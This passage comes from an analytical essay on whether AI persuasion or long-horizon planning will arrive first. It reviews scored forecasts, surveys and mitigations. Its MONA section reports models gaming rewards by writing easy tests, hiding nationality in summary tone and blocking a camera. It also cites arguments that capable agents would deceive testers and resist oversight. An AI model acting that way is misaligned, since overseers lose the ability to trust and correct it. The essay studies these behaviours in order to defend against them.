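Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting benchmark scores. Each starts from either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Two predict the score directly with an S-shaped curve. The other four first predict a general measure of capability with a straight line, then use an S-shaped curve to turn that measure into a score. This measure is either the weighted combination of benchmark scores or an Elo rating, calculated from the choices of website users who pick the better of two models' answers.

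The researchers tested the methods on 38 models by fitting each method to older models and using it to predict the scores of newer ones. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for the leading models, in percentage points.

| General measure used | Starting from release date | Starting from computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Combined benchmark score | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
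| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |

Predicting from the release date through a general measure worked best. This gives the single-factor model some support, although the test was fairly easy. Some of the forecast periods were only two months long, and the benchmarks were mainly questions and short problems. Leading models are also few by definition, so each error is calculated from little data.

For AI agents, the researchers used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, then used that rating to predict its benchmark score. They made one set of forecasts for agents with simple software and another based on the best published results. For January 2026, they predicted that agents with simple software would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and 55% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The forecasts based on the best published results were 87% and 66%. On RE-Bench,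 which tests machine-learning research, they predicted that agents with simple software would score 0.73, where 1 is the level of a human expert.

The programming forecast did fairly well. The best-known result by January was the 80.9% Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six points below the higher forecast and within the method's typical error. Pimpale and colleagues had worried that their forecasts would be too low, because their data mostly predated models that reason at length before answering. Their curve assumed that a perfect score was possible, which faulty test questions would prevent. The other two forecasts are harder to grade, since companies have allowed different numbers of attempts on Cybench and often run only part of RE-Bench.

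Other forecasts have been too cautious. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that its author's January 2026 predictions for software looked much too conservative within weeks. A forecaster should therefore widen the range in both directions instead of always adding or subtracting a few months.

Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts also show that the predicted order can depend on how much effort goes into getting good results from a model. Using the best published results, they expected agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 and on Cybench around December 2026. Using results from simple software, they expected the reverse order, with Cybench in June 2027 and SWE-bench Verified in January 2028. Developers had put far more work into getting good results on SWE-bench Verified, so assuming less effort delayed its date more. The same could happen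 with persuasion and planning if developers build elaborate tools for long projects while researchers test persuasion with little more than a prompt.

Their ranges were also wide. The 95% interval for matching experts on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033, with a central estimate of December 2026. In all three cases, the range extended further after the central estimate than before it, which is another reason to avoid symmetrical normal curves.

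Persuasion has no comparable series of scores to extend, so forecasters have to estimate the dates of Barnes's persuasion milestones, and the uncertainty in those dates, mostly by judgement. A precise trend for planning doesn't remove this uncertainty from the gap between the planning and persuasion dates, because the gap depends on both.

### Sudden usefulness after gradual improvement

AI can become useful for a job suddenly even if its underlying ability improves steadily. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the plan less than 1% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. A short persuasive chat has no such chain of steps, so a slightly better chatbot would usually move opinions only slightly further.

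METR's results suggest a slower change for planning than this example implies, partly because agents can notice and correct mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 3.4 doublings longer than its 80% horizon. If the curve of success against task length keeps that slope as models improve, the horizon must double about 6.8 times for success on tasks of a given length to rise from 20% to 80%. At four months per doubling, that would take more than two years. Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least two doublings longer than its 80% horizon, which implies at least 16 months for the same rise.

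A small rise in an agent's success rate can change whether people use it. Suppose a job takes someone eight hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes two. If the attempt fails, she has to do the job herself. Using the agent saves time on average only if it succeeds more than 25% of the time, so a modest improvement from 20% to 30% makes it worth using. Many programmers noticed a change like this during 2025, when they went from asking AI for help with code to handing over whole tasks. METR's horizon grew by only about 2.4 doublings between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and Claude Opus 4.5 in November.

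The date when AI becomes capable of long-horizon planning may differ considerably from the date when people start relying on it to plan. Confirming an AI companion's influence takes months, so planning could seem to arrive first even if the persuasive system came earlier.

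## Published forecasts of the order and how they have fared

Very few people have published a probability that one AI capability will arrive before another. Barnes did so for persuasion and planning in 2021. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted an order in 2023 but gave no probability. Other forecasts only imply an order by giving separate dates or odds for several capabilities. Most forecasts about software and mathematics could be scored, but the persuasion half of an order forecast has usually been too vague to score or has depended on a test that later disappeared.

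### How to score an order forecast

A forecast of which milestone will come first is settled as soon as one of them arrives. If it also requires a minimum gap between them, it can take longer to settle.

| Situation | "Persuasion comes first" | "Persuasion comes first by at least a year" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has arrived | Open | Open |
| Persuasion arrived six months ago, planning hasn't | True | Open |
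| Persuasion arrived 18 months ago, planning hasn't | True | True |
| Planning arrived six months after persuasion | True | False |
| Planning has arrived, persuasion hasn't | False | False |

To use the table, a scorer has to know whether each milestone has arrived. Each milestone therefore needs wording that people on both sides would apply in the same way, and a test that will still exist at the deadline. The scorer also has to keep to the original wording, since it is tempting to count an easier achievement reached along the way.

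Some forecast orders are true almost by definition. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) forecasts two milestones. The first is an automated coder, so valuable that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The second is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Those tasks include programming, so the second milestone can hardly come before the first. Kokotajlo's real predictions are the median date for the automated coder, mid-2028, and the gap between the two milestones.

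### Early forecasts by Kokotajlo and Barnes

In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued that powerful persuasion tools might arrive before AGI because weak versions already existed and could improve without general intelligence. He expected slow progress and better defences, and gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment. He gave no date or probability for the order, so nobody can score his main claim.

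One of his smaller guesses, which is easier to check, was that chatbots too limited to be good conversation partners might still be good coaches for human persuaders. The experiments with elite debaters suggested the opposite, because chatbots beat the debaters but were not much help as coaches.

Kokotajlo was much more specific in *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a story that describes each year from 2022 to 2026. In the story's 2024, political campaigns and governments train large models to change opinions, and companies train chatbots to nudge users towards approved views. AI assistants don't work well enough for serious economic tasks until 2026. By then censorship and propaganda have divided the internet into separate territories, including one for the Western left and one for the Western right. The story implies that effective AI propaganda comes about two years before useful assistants.

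In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the story with Kokotajlo. By Kokotajlo's account, the second development in his sequence, useful assistants, arrived at about the time he expected, and he was pleased with that prediction. He said he had "basically missed" on the first, propaganda, which happened on a smaller scale than he had feared.

This was a failure to predict how people would use AI, and it is much weaker evidence about what AI could do. GPT-4, a model from 2023, was already out-arguing ordinary people in experiments. Kokotajlo suggested that technology companies had become less willing to take political sides. He and Collier also thought companies would struggle to measure their influence on users well enough to train for it.

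Kokotajlo was also unsure how far off his forecast was. People who run covert influence campaigns don't publish their results, so he thought the campaigns' effect might be negligible, or might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing. Even a clearly worded forecast about secret activity may never be resolved.

An overall grade can hide this kind of failure. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists exceptions, including that the rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen. Most of the story's predictions about the technology did well, but its implied order had only two parts, and the propaganda prediction was one of them.

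The story was also too late on Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Kokotajlo expected AI to match human experts in 2025, but a system called Cicero reached a comparable level in 2022. As Kokotajlo remembers it, Cicero's developers hid that it was an AI because they thought players who knew could trick it into giving up its resources. Cicero's success is therefore weak evidence about Barnes's highly competent persuader, whose listeners know they are talking to an AI.

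Barnes's forecast is the most useful of the early ones because she asked about the order directly. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, she estimated the chance that each kind of persuasion would become technically possible at least a year before "long-horizon strategic planning". She gave 15% for highly competent persuasion and 30% each for the companion bot and the assistant bot. She called these "very made-up numbers" and expected them to change a lot with more thought.

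All three forecasts are still open. Nobody has shown a system that meets her planning milestone or run the tests that would show whether AI has reached the persuasion milestones. She discussed reasons to expect persuasive AI within five to ten years, between about 2026 and 2031, so it is too early to call persuasive AI late. If researchers found in 2028 that a companion bot had been feasible since 2025, they would have to measure the gap from 2025.

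Even a clear result would be weak evidence of whether 30% was a good estimate. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Barnes would score 0.09 on the companion bot forecast if the year-long lead didn't appear and 0.49 if it did, while someone who had said 50% would score 0.25 either way. Her three forecasts also share a planning date, so all three could fail at once if an AI planner arrived early. They should therefore count as closer to one result than to three.

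### Ngo's list for the end of 2025

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed ordering capabilities by how long tasks take people. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), he called a system a "one-hour AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have an hour, and he defined AGIs for other lengths of time the same way. Persuasion appears at several points on his scale, since justifying an opinion takes a minute, therapy an hour and negotiating a business deal a day. Carrying out a medium-term plan, such as founding a startup, takes a month. On this view, AI should be capable of short persuasion long before months-long planning, but persuasion that takes months should not have the same lead.

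Ngo then listed what neural networks would do by the end of 2025, giving each item more than a 50% chance. He also listed what the best people would still do better. The verdicts below are judgements based partly on evidence that Ajeya Cotra collected in Planned Obsolescence (2026) to score her own forecasts.

| Ngo's prediction for the end of 2025 | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs, codes and distributes whole apps, except the most complex | Probably right | Programmers were handing whole tasks to agents during 2025 |
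| AI beats anyone at any ten-minute office task on a computer | Wrong | OpenAI reported passing the average human score on a computer-use test only in March 2026 |
| AI generates coherent five-minute films | Probably wrong | Cotra had no clear example of a four-minute story from a single prompt in August 2026 |
| AI writes better real-world plans than any individual, averaged across many fields | Unsettled | It would take a contest that judged plans by their results |
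| 5% of US adults report several romantic or sexual interactions with a chatbot, and 1% a strong attachment | Unsettled | It depends on a representative survey of adults |
| The best people are still better at pursuing a plan over several days | Right | The leading model's 50% time horizon on software was about five hours |
| The best people are still better at scientific breakthroughs | Right | AI began settling open mathematical questions in large numbers only in mid-2026 |

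The verdicts on several other items depend heavily on the choice of judge or test, including whether AI could do better than most peer reviewers and whether it had human-level awareness of its own situation. Ngo was right about the item closest to long-horizon planning, but one item doesn't establish an order. The prediction about attachment to chatbots, which is the closest to Barnes's companion bot, has no verdict.

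A commenter on Ngo's post questioned whether task length is a good guide to order. The commenter thought AI might soon be able to summarise an enormous book but would need new algorithms to invent a new kind of laser sensor, even though each task might take a person a month. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't master all month-long tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together than people would otherwise guess.

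Kokotajlo also disagreed with Ngo about speed. In 2023 Ngo guessed very roughly that AI would take six or seven years to become able to act coherently over several days, and that the length of tasks it could manage would grow tenfold every 18 months. Kokotajlo expected AI to manage multi-day plans by the end of 2027 and thought growth would accelerate. METR's software horizon grew at least tenfold every 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo has been closer on software so far, although Ngo was predicting performance on most cognitive tasks.

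### Whether Altman was right

On 25 October 2023 Altman wrote on X that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before" it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes". The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) argued that he had been right.

The strongest evidence for Altman's forecast appeared after that article. AI systems beat champion debaters at changing opinions in a text chat, probably by autumn 2025, and later raised more money than professional canvassers. No system had superhuman general ability at that time, and models were still poor at designing AI evaluations in November 2026. If beating experts in a text chat counts as superhuman persuasion, it arrived before superhuman general ability and is already more than a year ahead.

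It is less clear whether this achievement counts as "superhuman". When limited to human speed and length, an AI only tied with the debaters, and the text contests don't show whether AI is more persuasive than a gifted speaker in the same room or a friend of many years. Altman didn't mention any of these conditions or say how much earlier "well before" meant.

The Decoder relied mostly on a different kind of evidence, including lawsuits by parents whose teenage sons had killed themselves after intense conversations with chatbots. It also described a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man who died after a fall on his way to meet a chatbot persona that had given him a made-up address. In a Common Sense Media survey it cited, 72% of US teenagers had used AI companions and 52% used them regularly.

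These cases are good reasons to worry about chatbots, but they don't test Altman's prediction because they don't compare chatbots with human persuaders. The lawsuits' claims about causes are also in dispute, and OpenAI denies causing the death in the case against it. The Decoder concluded that a chatbot's social presence alone can make it dangerous, without superintelligence. That may be true, but having a serious effect on some users is a much easier milestone than superhuman persuasion.

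Altman's order was also a fairly safe bet, because an AI with superhuman general intelligence would presumably be superhuman at persuasion too. The risky part of his forecast was how much earlier superhuman persuasion would arrive. His comparison also differs from Barnes's, because AI might learn to make months-long plans years before it is superhuman at everything. Altman was right about text-based persuasion, on a reasonable reading, but this is very weak evidence about whether persuasion will arrive a year before planning.

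### Forecasts about planning alone

Many more people have published forecasts of when AI will handle long tasks than of when it will become persuasive. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* collects dozens of forecasts and scores those that have come due. Most predictions about 2025 overestimated AI, though Taylor notes that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect fast progress.

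Her collection includes the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser's prediction that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. By METR's measure, Claude Mythos Preview met this prediction at a 50% success rate but not at 80%, so an employer who expected a reliable day's work would probably say he was wrong.

Cotra published more detailed forecasts in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. In each of five areas, she chose one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. She scored the forecasts on 13 August, with help from two AI models.

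| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Status in August | Task with a 20% chance | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
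| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Video | Make a four-minute film with a simple plot | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a basic two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |

Cotra concluded that mathematics was well ahead of her predictions and logistics roughly on track. Across all five areas, AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She found the journal paper milestone ambiguous because AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the results well enough to write the paper themselves.

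Cotra gave the same odds in every area, so she did not predict whether AI would progress faster in mathematics or logistics. It progressed faster in mathematics, on both the easier and the harder tasks. This fits Wei's argument about checkable work, and suggests that dates forecast for software or mathematics will be too early if applied to general planning. Cotra warned that even her logistics tasks may overstate AI's ability, because she chose tasks that were easy to specify.

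The children's party was hard to score because the result depended both on what agents could do and on whether anyone had used one this way. One AI model's assessment was that an agent had probably organised such a party without anyone publishing it, and the other's was that it hadn't happened. Cotra leaned towards the second view, but thought an agent might manage it if someone spent more than a party is worth. Her January rules assumed that the AI would cost about as much as paying a person, so a very expensive success might not count. She was more confident about the wedding, because a company that could sell such a service would have good reason to advertise it.

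Cotra's forecast for METR's time horizon was too low. Her median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was around 40 hours. If press accounts of METR's November update are right, the best models reached about 40 hours. None of her ten tasks measured persuasion, so her record can help establish when planning emerged but not whether persuasion came first.

### Surveys and panels

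The closest thing to a large forecast of both persuasion and autonomy comes from the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports the results of a survey of 421 people, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Respondents predicted, among other things, whether OpenAI would give a model certain risk ratings by the end of 2025.

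The survey asked about a High rating for persuasion but only a Medium rating for autonomy, so the answers couldn't be compared. The different levels made sense for tracking the next step in each category, because persuasion was already at Medium and autonomy was at Low. Persuasion had therefore reached Medium first, before the survey opened.

On a companion question, forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a High rating for persuasion at 15% (*OpenAI flags high AI persuasion risk by 2025*). If they had given Medium autonomy an 80% chance, the chance that autonomy alone would arrive by the deadline would be between 65%, the difference between the two probabilities, and 80%. If both arrived in time, their order could not be inferred from the two probabilities. Forecasters can avoid this problem by asking directly which milestone will come first and including "neither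 by the deadline" among the answers.

Autonomy reached Medium in January 2025, so the question about it resolved as yes. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April, and AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) said that the persuasion question would therefore resolve as ambiguous. The question about High risk in biology and other weapons would also resolve as ambiguous, because OpenAI had redefined the category. A question about a specific experiment, such as a contest against elite debaters, could still have been resolved after OpenAI changed its policy.

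The survey did better on questions about regularly published numbers. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public concern about AI. On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, respondents predicted 88% and the best result was 81%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. An error of that size would matter if two milestones were a few months apart, but it is much easier to learn from than an ambiguous result.

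Readers can misinterpret an expert panel's forecasts even when the questions are carefully worded. In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which presents a panel of AI experts, a commenter objected that the report had described predicted vote shares as probabilities, and the institute reworded it. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win the election. Similarly, if a panel predicted that 60% of experts would eventually say persuasion came first, that would not mean there was a 60% probability that persuasion came first.

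*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger Delphi study, in which 272 experts gave anonymous ratings, saw one another's reasons and then revised their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, they estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause different levels of harm in the next five years, but not which would come first. They made these estimates once assuming business as usual and once assuming practical safety measures. They also rated who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was most responsible for dealing with it.

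The experts ranked "dangerous capabilities" among the most severe risks. On average, they gave the category a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual, where a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The category combined persuasion and manipulation with deception, cyber-offence, weapons development, AI development and other abilities, so an expert worried only about cyberattacks could have given the same answer as one worried only about persuasion. Its description didn't list long-horizon planning.

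Even separate ratings for persuasion and planning would not have shown which would arrive first. A capability that arrived in 2026 and did modest harm could be rated lower than one that arrived in 2030 and did enormous harm. Saeri and colleagues designed their questions to help governments and companies decide which risks need the most attention, and that depends on the size of the harm as well as the date.

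## Choosing mitigations that fit the expected order

The expected order matters most for measures that must be in place before a particular milestone. The early priority is to protect how people get information and make decisions if persuasion comes first, and to keep agents under control if planning does.

Because nobody knows the order, a planner has to weigh each measure by the chance it will be needed. Barnes gave at most a 30% chance that any of her persuasion milestones would lead by a year or more. Suppose one measure helps only in that case, while another costs the same and helps under either order. The first is better only if it does more than three times as much good when needed. The planner also has to consider lead time, because a law can take effect within months of passing, but a tool that depends on public trust may take years to spread, so its developers have to start while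 the order is still uncertain.

### Limiting persuasive systems

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes lists four ways society could protect itself:

- limit how common highly persuasive AI becomes, or how much time people spend with it;
- identify systems that manipulate people, then ban them or attach warnings;
- give people AI filters that separate manipulative content from useful information;
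- strengthen people's own defences, for example by teaching critical thinking or helping them tell whether they are talking to a human.

She thought it would be hard to keep persuasive AI rare because so many people are excited about building powerful AI. It now looks even harder, because written persuasion has come mostly as a by-product of general ability. A developer could avoid it only by holding back the whole model.

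Developers can still train a model to refuse some requests. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would try to persuade a simulated user on 600 topics, from the merits of cake to kidnapping. Many leading models tried even on harmful topics. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, did so in about 30% of the most ethically fraught cases. The researchers told Google about Gemini's results, and a later version of Gemini 2.5 tried to argue for extreme positions less often, by more than 50 percentage points.

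Training can therefore change this propensity quickly, but further training can reverse the change. After the researchers trained GPT-4o on harmful examples, it almost never refused. Refusals also don't prevent most political persuasion, since a request to argue about the pension age isn't harmful.

Barnes wanted to identify manipulative systems by having developers open their models to outside audits and build tests for deception. A company might first guarantee that a model is truthful in a few narrow situations and then extend the guarantee. She also described ways such rules could fail. In one, regulators require AI systems to explain their answers but don't define a correct explanation well enough, so companies train the systems to give reasons that merely sound plausible.

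Barnes doubted that people's own defences would keep up with better AI. Evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive supports her view. Proof that an account belongs to a human would still help against one tactic, using thousands of fake accounts to create the appearance of a majority.

### Why filters would have to come early

Barnes was most hopeful about identifying manipulative systems and giving people filters. For example, she suggested a browser extension that rewrites text or edits video to keep the ideas but remove the charisma. In her optimistic scenario, most people use extensions that hide any advertisement or article that doesn't come from a certified human or a certified truthful AI.

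She argues that developers have to build these filters and earn people's trust before AI persuasion becomes too powerful. Once highly persuasive systems are common, whoever controls them can use them to take over any effort to certify which AI is truthful. They could persuade the public that an honest certifier is biased, or that their own product is the honest one. People who already rely on a trustworthy filter would be protected, because the filter would catch the manipulation before it reached them.

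AI systems already out-argue experts in short text chats, but nobody has shown that the systems' owners can control public debate, so the deadline for launching defenses has probably not passed. It could still be close, because trust spreads slowly. If a filter needed five years to become popular and a dangerous companion bot arrived in 2030, the filter would need to have launched by 2025.

Early adoption has a weakness that Barnes doesn't discuss. A filter trained to recognise the tactics of 2027 would need updates to recognise those of 2030, and whoever controlled the updates would come under pressure to favour one side. People who let an AI choose most of what they read are also doing what Barnes's assistant-bot milestone describes, so a popular filter would give its owner the kind of influence it was supposed to prevent. Early adoption helps only if whoever runs the filter stays honest,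 so the choice of who runs it matters as much as when people adopt it.

A more basic objection is that people don't agree on a standard of truth for the filter to apply. The commenter who raised the problem of philosophy thought solving it was crucial to any defence against AI persuasion. A filter can check the date of a treaty, but to judge whether an argument about abortion is manipulative or merely strong, it needs some view of what counts as good moral reasoning. Barnes shared part of this worry, warning that even a careful effort to make AI truthful could lock in people's existing biases. She also criticised Facebook's fact-checking for appealing to experts instead of giving good arguments, and for removing posts that suggested COVID-19 had come from a laboratory.

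Her partial answer is to let a certified AI report what different groups believe when they disagree. Another partial answer is to check only factual claims. This would catch many of the inaccurate claims that the more persuasive chatbots made, but miss the selective use of true facts. Fact-checking filters are therefore worth building before philosophers agree, but they would do little to protect the way people reflect on their values, where Barnes came to think the larger risk might lie.

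### Targeting the means of persuasion

Companies' policies mostly prohibit harmful outcomes, such as content that encourages self-harm. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that outcomes depend heavily on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. They propose that developers also target the methods an AI uses to persuade. In their view, a system that bypasses someone's judgement harms that person's autonomy even if the resulting decision is good.

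They rank these methods by risk so that developers know where to start. Deception and manipulative strategies such as gaslighting rank highest, followed by building rapport and seeming human. Personalisation ranks lowest because a system can tailor honest reasons to a listener without impairing her judgement.

The easiest way for a developer to act on this ranking is to instruct the model to avoid certain tactics, but such instructions are fragile, and it is often unclear why one works and another doesn't. A second model can check replies for manipulation. A determined attacker can easily fool checkers that work from a definition and a few examples, and El-Sayed and colleagues report better results from models trained on 100 to 10,000 examples. Testers can also try to provoke the model into gaslighting or fearmongering before release. The researchers were preparing experiments in which a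 model would try to talk volunteers into harmless acts, such as downloading a fake virus.

Later work by Google DeepMind suggests that this approach would protect autonomy more than it would reduce persuasion. When Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro not to deceive people, it used manipulative tactics far less often but changed about as many people's minds on public policy. A developer could therefore remove nearly all the manipulation from a model that still gives its owner great influence over voters. That would be a success if the concern is unfair methods, but not if it is concentrated power.

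Barnes recommended acting earlier, during training, by no longer rewarding models according to simple customer feedback. OpenAI's experience with the flattering version of GPT-4o makes this one of the better-supported proposals, and its usefulness doesn't depend on which capability arrives first.

### Could a product limit message length?

When researchers limited a chatbot to human speed and length, it no longer outperformed coached debaters. This suggests that making persuasive chatbots write less and more slowly could be a simple safeguard. An outsider could check compliance by counting words and timing replies, without having to decide what counts as manipulation.

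The word limit would reduce persuasion but not eliminate it, since the constrained chatbot's effect was only about 30% smaller than the unconstrained one's. The experiment tested the word limit only together with the delay.

A general limit on how much a model writes would ruin products that people use for long explanations or code. A company could apply the limit only to political conversations, but then it would need a reliable way to recognise them. The limit would also have to cover the whole conversation, because users could otherwise keep asking for more. It would remove accurate information along with false claims.

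Length limits make the most sense for chatbots that a campaign or advertiser sends out to persuade people, because the purpose is known in advance and the listener didn't ask for a long answer. They would do almost nothing about a companion bot, which can gain influence through short messages over many months. They also would not constrain a propagandist running an open model on his own computers.

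### Rules already in force

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. El-Sayed and colleagues quote the 2023 draft, whose main conditions survive in the final law. The ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm.

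The ban is thus narrow, because it applies only when both the method and the outcome meet its terms. A chatbot that changes votes by presenting accurate facts doesn't violate it. Causation is also hard to prove in a single case. An experiment can show that a chatbot shifts opinions on average, but a court has no control group for one person's decision.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most powerful models to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-offence; and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code covers the dangers of both persuasion and planning, so it doesn't depend on a forecast of which will emerge first. Three months after dropping persuasion from its own framework,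 OpenAI signed the code and so agreed to assess manipulation under it. Meta declined to sign.

California's companion chatbot law took effect in January 2026. Operators must make clear that a chatbot is artificial when a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Legislators removed a provision that would have dealt more directly with attachment by restricting unpredictable rewards that keep users coming back.

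China's rules on human-like AI services followed on 15 July 2026. Its internet regulator's December 2025 draft went further than California's law, requiring providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, intervene when someone seemed addicted, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. A company that measures dependence to reduce it also learns what increases it, so such a rule needs to limit how the company can use the data.

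Neither California's requirements nor the break reminders in China's draft address the part of Barnes's companion milestone about control over opinions. A bot could tell its user that it is artificial, remind her to take breaks, and still gradually change her politics.

### Rewarding an agent one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages long plans by rewarding an agent for everything that follows from an action. This also teaches it to cheat over several steps if the cheating earns reward and nobody notices. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns only from the reward for its current step, but part of that reward comes from an overseer who judges how useful the step is likely to be later.

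If r<sub>i</sub> is the immediate reward for step i, and the task has T steps, ordinary training (leaving out any discount for later rewards) chooses the action that maximises the expected value of

r<sub>i</sub> + r<sub>i+1</sub> + … + r<sub>T</sub>

MONA instead maximises

r<sub>i</sub> + A<sub>i</sub>

where A<sub>i</sub> is the overseer's approval. The approval must not depend on what actually happens afterwards. Suppose an agent runs a shop. Ordinary training on the year's profit would reinforce any series of actions that ended in a high profit, including a fraud that went undetected. Under MONA, a manager scores each step when the agent takes it, so a step that makes sense only as preparation for a hidden fraud earns the agent nothing extra.

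The researchers tested this in three small settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so easy that it could pass them with bad code. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

In another setting, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the constructed data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A model with ordinary training learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. A model trained with MONA didn't, and it scored about as well as possible without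 that information. The last setting was a simple grid game in which an agent could block a camera and collect its reward twice. Agents that optimised over a long horizon learned to do this, but the MONA agent didn't.

These results show that the method can work, but the language models took only two steps per task, far fewer than a plan lasting months would require. The protection is also easy to lose. The nationality trick returned when the researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the model later did with the summary.

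MONA also reduces performance somewhat, because an overseer won't approve a brilliant move that no human understands, such as move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. For current systems, Farquhar and colleagues recommend monitoring agents' actions more closely instead of using MONA.

MONA's main weakness is that it doesn't stop a model from cheating within a single step, so it can't eliminate flattery, and the agent still has a reason to manipulate whoever gives the approval. This matters less if long-horizon planning emerges while people can still reliably judge an AI's arguments. If persuasion emerges first, the overseer may be approving plans from a system that argues better than experts. Developers could reduce the risk by not letting the agent argue for its own actions, though overseers would then understand those actions less well.

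### Building fewer long-term planners

A more radical option is to avoid building agents at all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One component would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system's predictions could influence events, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. To prevent this, the system could answer as if it didn't exist.

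The same system could act as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms and block the action if the risk was too high. The paper also lists simpler ways to make agents safer, such as limiting them to one field, restricting what they can do, or letting them plan only over a short horizon.

The Scientist AI is still a research plan, and nobody has built one. A guardrail would also have to predict harm from plans that unfold over months, which is hard for the same reasons that planning is hard. The approach has the advantage of not depending on whether persuasion or long-horizon planning emerges first, because a system that gives honest probabilities could check a politician's claim or an agent's plan. It might therefore also serve as one of Barnes's filters.

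Some of the same researchers have proposed a legal limit. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They worry that an agent trained to maximise its reward has a strong incentive to stop people from ever withholding it. They doubt that tests would reveal this, because a capable agent has reason to deceive its testers. They therefore want governments to control the resources needed to build such agents and to require reporting that supports those controls.

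A ban on building "sufficiently capable" agents is difficult to apply because regulators can't easily tell in advance which agents qualify. They can measure computing power before training starts, but it is a crude guide to planning ability. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. Those sequences are a more direct measure of the danger, but regulators can observe them only after a developer has built the agent, which is too late for a ban on building it. A ban would also threaten the products that frontier companies rely on most for growth.

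The case for settling such rules early is stronger if persuasion is likely to come first, because a company or government with highly persuasive AI could use it to turn the public against limits on its agents.

### The training pauses of 2026

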